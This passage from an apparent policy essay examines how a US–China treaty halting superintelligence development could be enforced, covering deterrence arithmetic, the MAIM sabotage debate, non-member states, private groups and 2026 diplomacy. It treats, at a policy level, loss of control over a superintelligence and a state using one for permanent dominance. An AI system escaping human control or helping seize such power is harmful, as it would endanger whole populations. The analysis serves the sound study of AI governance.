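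The council's consensus rule is a bigger weakness. The United States and China would be its only initial members, and the draft makes no exception for a member under suspicion, so either could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding against itself. Blocking an inspection would look like an admission of guilt, but it would still keep the inspectors out. The other country's remaining option would be to act alone, which the draft allows. The two countries could act somewhat like a joint police force against smaller states, but between themselves the treaty depends on each fearing what the other would do.

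A member could leave with 12 months' notice. During that time it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. It could still be attacked if it later tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit this is hard to enforce, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters, or placing important infrastructure in third countries that could confiscate it. These would make leaving harder but also require each government to give its main rival power over part of its economy.

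### When cheating does not pay

Governments can deter cheating by denial, for example by keeping chips scarce, or by punishment, through sanctions or worse. In the simplest case, where a violator who is caught gains nothing, cheating does not pay if

chance of detection × loss if caught > chance of escape × gain from success.

With a 30 per cent chance of detection and a 70 per cent chance of escape, the loss must exceed 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, times the gain. If a government expected a covert project to be worth $10 billion, a penalty would have to cost it more than $23 billion to deter it.

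| Chance of detection | Loss needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 30% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 70% | 0.4 |
| 90% | 0.1 |

Detection deters violations only if other governments act on it. If they responded to just half of the violations they found, a 30 per cent chance of detection would mean only a 15 per cent chance of a response, and the loss would have to be 5.7 times the gain to deter a violation. Long projects are easier to deter because there is more time to detect them. With an independent 30 per cent chance of detection each year, a three-year project has a 66 per cent chance of being caught, and a loss of about half the gain is enough. Keeping chips scarce therefore helps even if inspections don't improve, because a project with fewer chips takes longer.

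Denying a project chips also reduces its expected gain. If a project has so few chips that it would have only a one in five chance of success if undetected, and the chance of detection is 30 per cent, the loss from being caught has to be only about 0.5 times the gain from success to deter it. The loss would have to be about 2.3 times the gain if the project were certain to succeed when undetected.

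The threat of punishment loses most of its force when a state expects cheating to bring a decisive advantage. If a government values permanent dominance at 100 times the worst loss that others could inflict, only a detection rate above 99 per cent would deter it. Even nuclear inspectors aim for a lower rate than that at declared sites. A state that controlled a superintelligence could also presumably force others to lift their sanctions. And a government that suspects its rival of cheating may decide that complying is riskier than cheating. In these cases, enforcers have to rely on making the AI project fail.

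However, the supposed gain may not exist. Suppose leaders see a 30 per cent chance that a superintelligence would destroy their own country. If they think that outcome is more than 2.3 times as bad as winning would be good, the project's expected harm exceeds its expected benefit, even without inspectors. This reasoning underlies Yudkowsky and Soares's view that a government that understood the danger would not race. It applies only to leaders who believe in the danger, who are also the ones who need the least deterring.

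### Deterrence by sabotage

Some writers think states will restrain one another without any treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes this case. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. The paper argues that a state whose rival is close to superintelligence may end up at the rival's mercy if the rival keeps control of the system, or at the system's mercy, along with everyone else, if the rival loses control. The state therefore has a reason to wreck the project first, and every government that knows this has a reason not to start one. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. The threats would run from covert interference with training, through open cyberattacks, to strikes on data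 centres. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that capable states would probably make such threats anyway, and that the right measures could make the situation stable.

States have sabotaged dangerous programmes before. Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. It adds that mutual sabotage would be stable only if each side could both see enough of the other's work and disrupt it.

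MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) accepts that states will act if a rival tries to build superintelligence, but doubts that the threat of sabotage would reliably deter the rival. It tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line, the point at which a state would respond. A rival must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing the line, and other states must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly.

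Hendrycks has suggested a red line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, which he expects to take months and to be visible from outside. MIRI objects that such research might move too fast for anyone to respond, and that a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. OpenAI's recent experience supports the second objection, because its agents complete a growing share of its research tasks and it is hard to say at what share a foreign government should intervene.

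*Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's review of the debate, collects two replies. An unclear line can still deter, as NATO's does when Russian pilots don't know exactly what would get them shot down. A state can also show where its line is by starting with minor sabotage and escalating only if the rival continues. Both replies are reasonable for a slow contest, but they are weaker if the dangerous stage lasts only a few months, because the two sides would be learning where the lines are during the crisis.

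A foreign government also has to judge from spies' reports what a model will be able to do, which even the model's developers often can't predict. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs the information from inspections before it can know when to carry out the threat. Delaney suggests that Chinese intelligence could probably follow American projects closely, since American laboratories are unlikely to have good enough security to prevent it. He also suggests that people who want this kind of deterrence should avoid giving data centres the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see in. But weaker security would also help thieves copy the models, including criminal groups that could never afford to train a frontier model.

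Sabotage may also delay a project without stopping it. According to MIRI, Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but never halted them. A developer can return to an earlier copy of its model and may have chips at many sites. Delaney cites the reply that most computing power is still concentrated enough to attack, and that moving it underground or spreading it out would take time and money. This is true of today's large data centres, but applies least to a covert project, whose builders would plan for secrecy from the start.

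If sabotage can't guarantee that an AI project fails, deterrence has to depend on punishment, which carries a greater risk of war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney puts the chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, will delay AI by six months or more at about 25 per cent. He multiplies three estimates: a 70 per cent chance that China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it would then attack, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. These inputs are guesses, but they show that the delay depends on several conditions all being met.

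MIRI would solve this by drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Other states can monitor these more easily than the progress of a model, and they would have longer to respond. The draft treaty draws the line there, and an unregistered cluster is a far clearer violation than research that has become too automated. But drawing the line early makes the threat of force less believable. Seventeen H100s would cost about $527,000 and exceed the treaty's limit for unregistered clusters, and no government would bomb a nuclear power over them. Small violations therefore need lighter penalties that governments will impose.

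Force also has drawbacks that calculations about deterrence leave out. The Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025 damaged the sites but also made the nuclear material there harder to track. In September 2026, when the United States was at war with Iran, Trump and Xi were still calling on Iran to honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A strike on an AI project might destroy the chips but leave the researchers, the code and a copy of the model.

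### States outside the agreement

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. Countries outside the agreement would therefore take longer to become a problem, but any long agreement would have to deal with them.

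The draft relies mainly on denying technology to non-members. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and would need permission to sell them other advanced chips, a category broad enough to include the processors in phones and laptops. This would make staying outside extremely expensive. It would also hurt a country's whole population, including people who have nothing to do with AI, and give its government a strong reason to build its own chip industry. China's efforts suggest that a large state can make progress towards one, even if US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is right that China is still many years behind.

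Deciding whether to give non-members cloud access is harder. Under the draft, companies in non-member states could still rent monitored chips located in member states, although members could ban this too. Renting lets inspectors see some of what outsiders are computing and reduces outsiders' need for their own chips. But a country that can get most of what it wants without joining has less reason to join. As a compromise, members could rent chips to outsiders only for running approved models, which would reserve training for members.

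Expertise is the hardest thing to deny these states. The treaty's ban on assisting prohibited research would apply wherever the research took place. US export law already treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export, which gives governments a legal model for part of this ban. But governments can't make people forget what they know, and a non-member could offer a few dozen experienced researchers very high salaries. Paying such researchers well to do permitted work at home may be more effective than threatening them.

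The draft combines these restrictions with inducements. Only members would have the right to make and own large numbers of AI chips, under monitoring, and they might also receive security guarantees and access to shared AI infrastructure. The bargain resembles that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers peaceful nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons. It would appeal most to countries that depend on imported chips. A major military power might also want a seat on the Executive Council, and Scher and colleagues expect such states to join only if it suits their interests.

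President Trump said in November 2026 that he would forbid American companies to build data centres outside the United States, though he had not yet discussed the idea with his advisers, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. Such a ban would reduce the number of chips abroad, making them easier to control. It would also leave the United States with less to offer countries it wanted to bring into an agreement.

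The threat of force is least useful against a nuclear-armed non-member, because an attack could start a nuclear war. If that state has few chips, denying it more chips may still be enough. If it already has a large stock and its own factories, neither denial nor force is a good option, which is why the agreement could not work without both the United States and China.

### Private groups

The draft would require each member to police its own territory, which includes having an agency to enforce the research ban, penalizing violators and searching for unregistered clusters. Police have powers that foreign inspectors lack, such as demanding sales records, questioning suppliers and searching buildings with a warrant. A private group in a country with competent police is therefore easier to stop than a foreign government, as long as someone notices the group.

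Sanctions have little effect on a group with no trade or embassies, so enforcement has to rely on imprisoning its members and denying it chips. Enforcement is hardest when the group is in a country that can't or won't police it. A coalition could offer that country's government money, equipment and investigators. The draft also allows member states to act against private groups directly, but a raid without the host country's consent is an attack on that country. Governments have carried out such raids against terrorists, but they would find it harder to justify one against a rented warehouse full of computers, especially if the evidence came from secret sources.

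### US–China diplomacy

The United States and China first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023. A follow-up meeting in Switzerland in 2024 went badly, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic question and turned the conversation to American export controls. That November, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration then showed little interest in further talks until the spring of 2026, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed both governments.

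In September, the United States proposed to China that the two countries warn each other about AI incidents that threaten national security, LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026) reported. After a summit in Washington that week, both governments announced a channel for such incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round of talks due by November. The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what information the two sides would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

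In November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

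Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. In its account of the meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, and Trump said they had agreed to create some joint safety mechanisms. Their understanding that humans must take part in military decisions remains unwritten. In the same week, Washington tightened its chip controls and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

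None of the announced measures limits AI training, requires either country to declare its chips, or allows inspections. The incident channel would come early in the path that Scher and colleagues sketch to their treaty. That path begins with joint declarations and secure communication, then adds advance notice of large training runs, and only later tests verification and sets limits.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says that before the two governments could use a channel to warn each other, they would have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on when to notify each other. US federal law still has no such reporting requirement, so the government could learn about an incident from the news. The channel also depends on governments choosing to disclose incidents. It could help contain an accident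 like the attack on Hugging Face, but a government running a covert project would be unlikely to use it to report itself.

### Political will or secrecy

Scher and colleagues think the main obstacle to a treaty is that leaders don't yet see the danger, and that they would accept the necessary checks once they did. Others think sovereignty and secrecy would block intrusive inspections even if leaders saw the danger. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Daley's argument that each new demand for proof exposes more secrets also supports this second view.

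The draft would require American and Chinese inspectors to be physically present and give written approval before any training run above 10^22 FLOP. A Chinese official could therefore stop an American company from training a model that 16 H100s could produce in less than three weeks. The registration rule would also cover military and intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues try to soften this with less physical access at sensitive sites, more automated checks and a ban on taking data away. But this would weaken inspections at the sites where a government would most likely put a covert project.

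Events in 2026 give some support to the claim about political will. In May, Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on AI governance. By the end of September, fear of what AI could do had led the two governments to agree to such talks, which earlier diplomacy had failed to achieve. The Soviet Union also eventually accepted missile inspections, so secrecy is not an absolute barrier to inspection. However, under everything Washington and Beijing have agreed so far, each can still decide what it reveals. Based on public accounts, neither appears to have asked for inspections, so their willingness to accept them has not been tested.

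A government that fears losing control of AI should be willing to give up some secrets to make sure its rival has stopped, but one that fears losing the race will guard the secrets that give it a lead. American officials mostly express the fear of losing the race. Bessent called the technological lead of American laboratories the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reported that Trump said at the November summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Political will is therefore missing today, and greater alarm about AI would not necessarily create it, since alarm can also make a government race harder.

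One early step in Scher's staged plan could test the two explanations. The United States and China would tell each other confidentially, once a year, where their important AI data centres are and how much capacity they have. Satellites already reveal most of the largest sites, so this would expose few secrets. If both governments said they feared superintelligence but refused even this step, secrecy would look like the main obstacle. If they agreed, the next test would be whether they let anyone check the lists.
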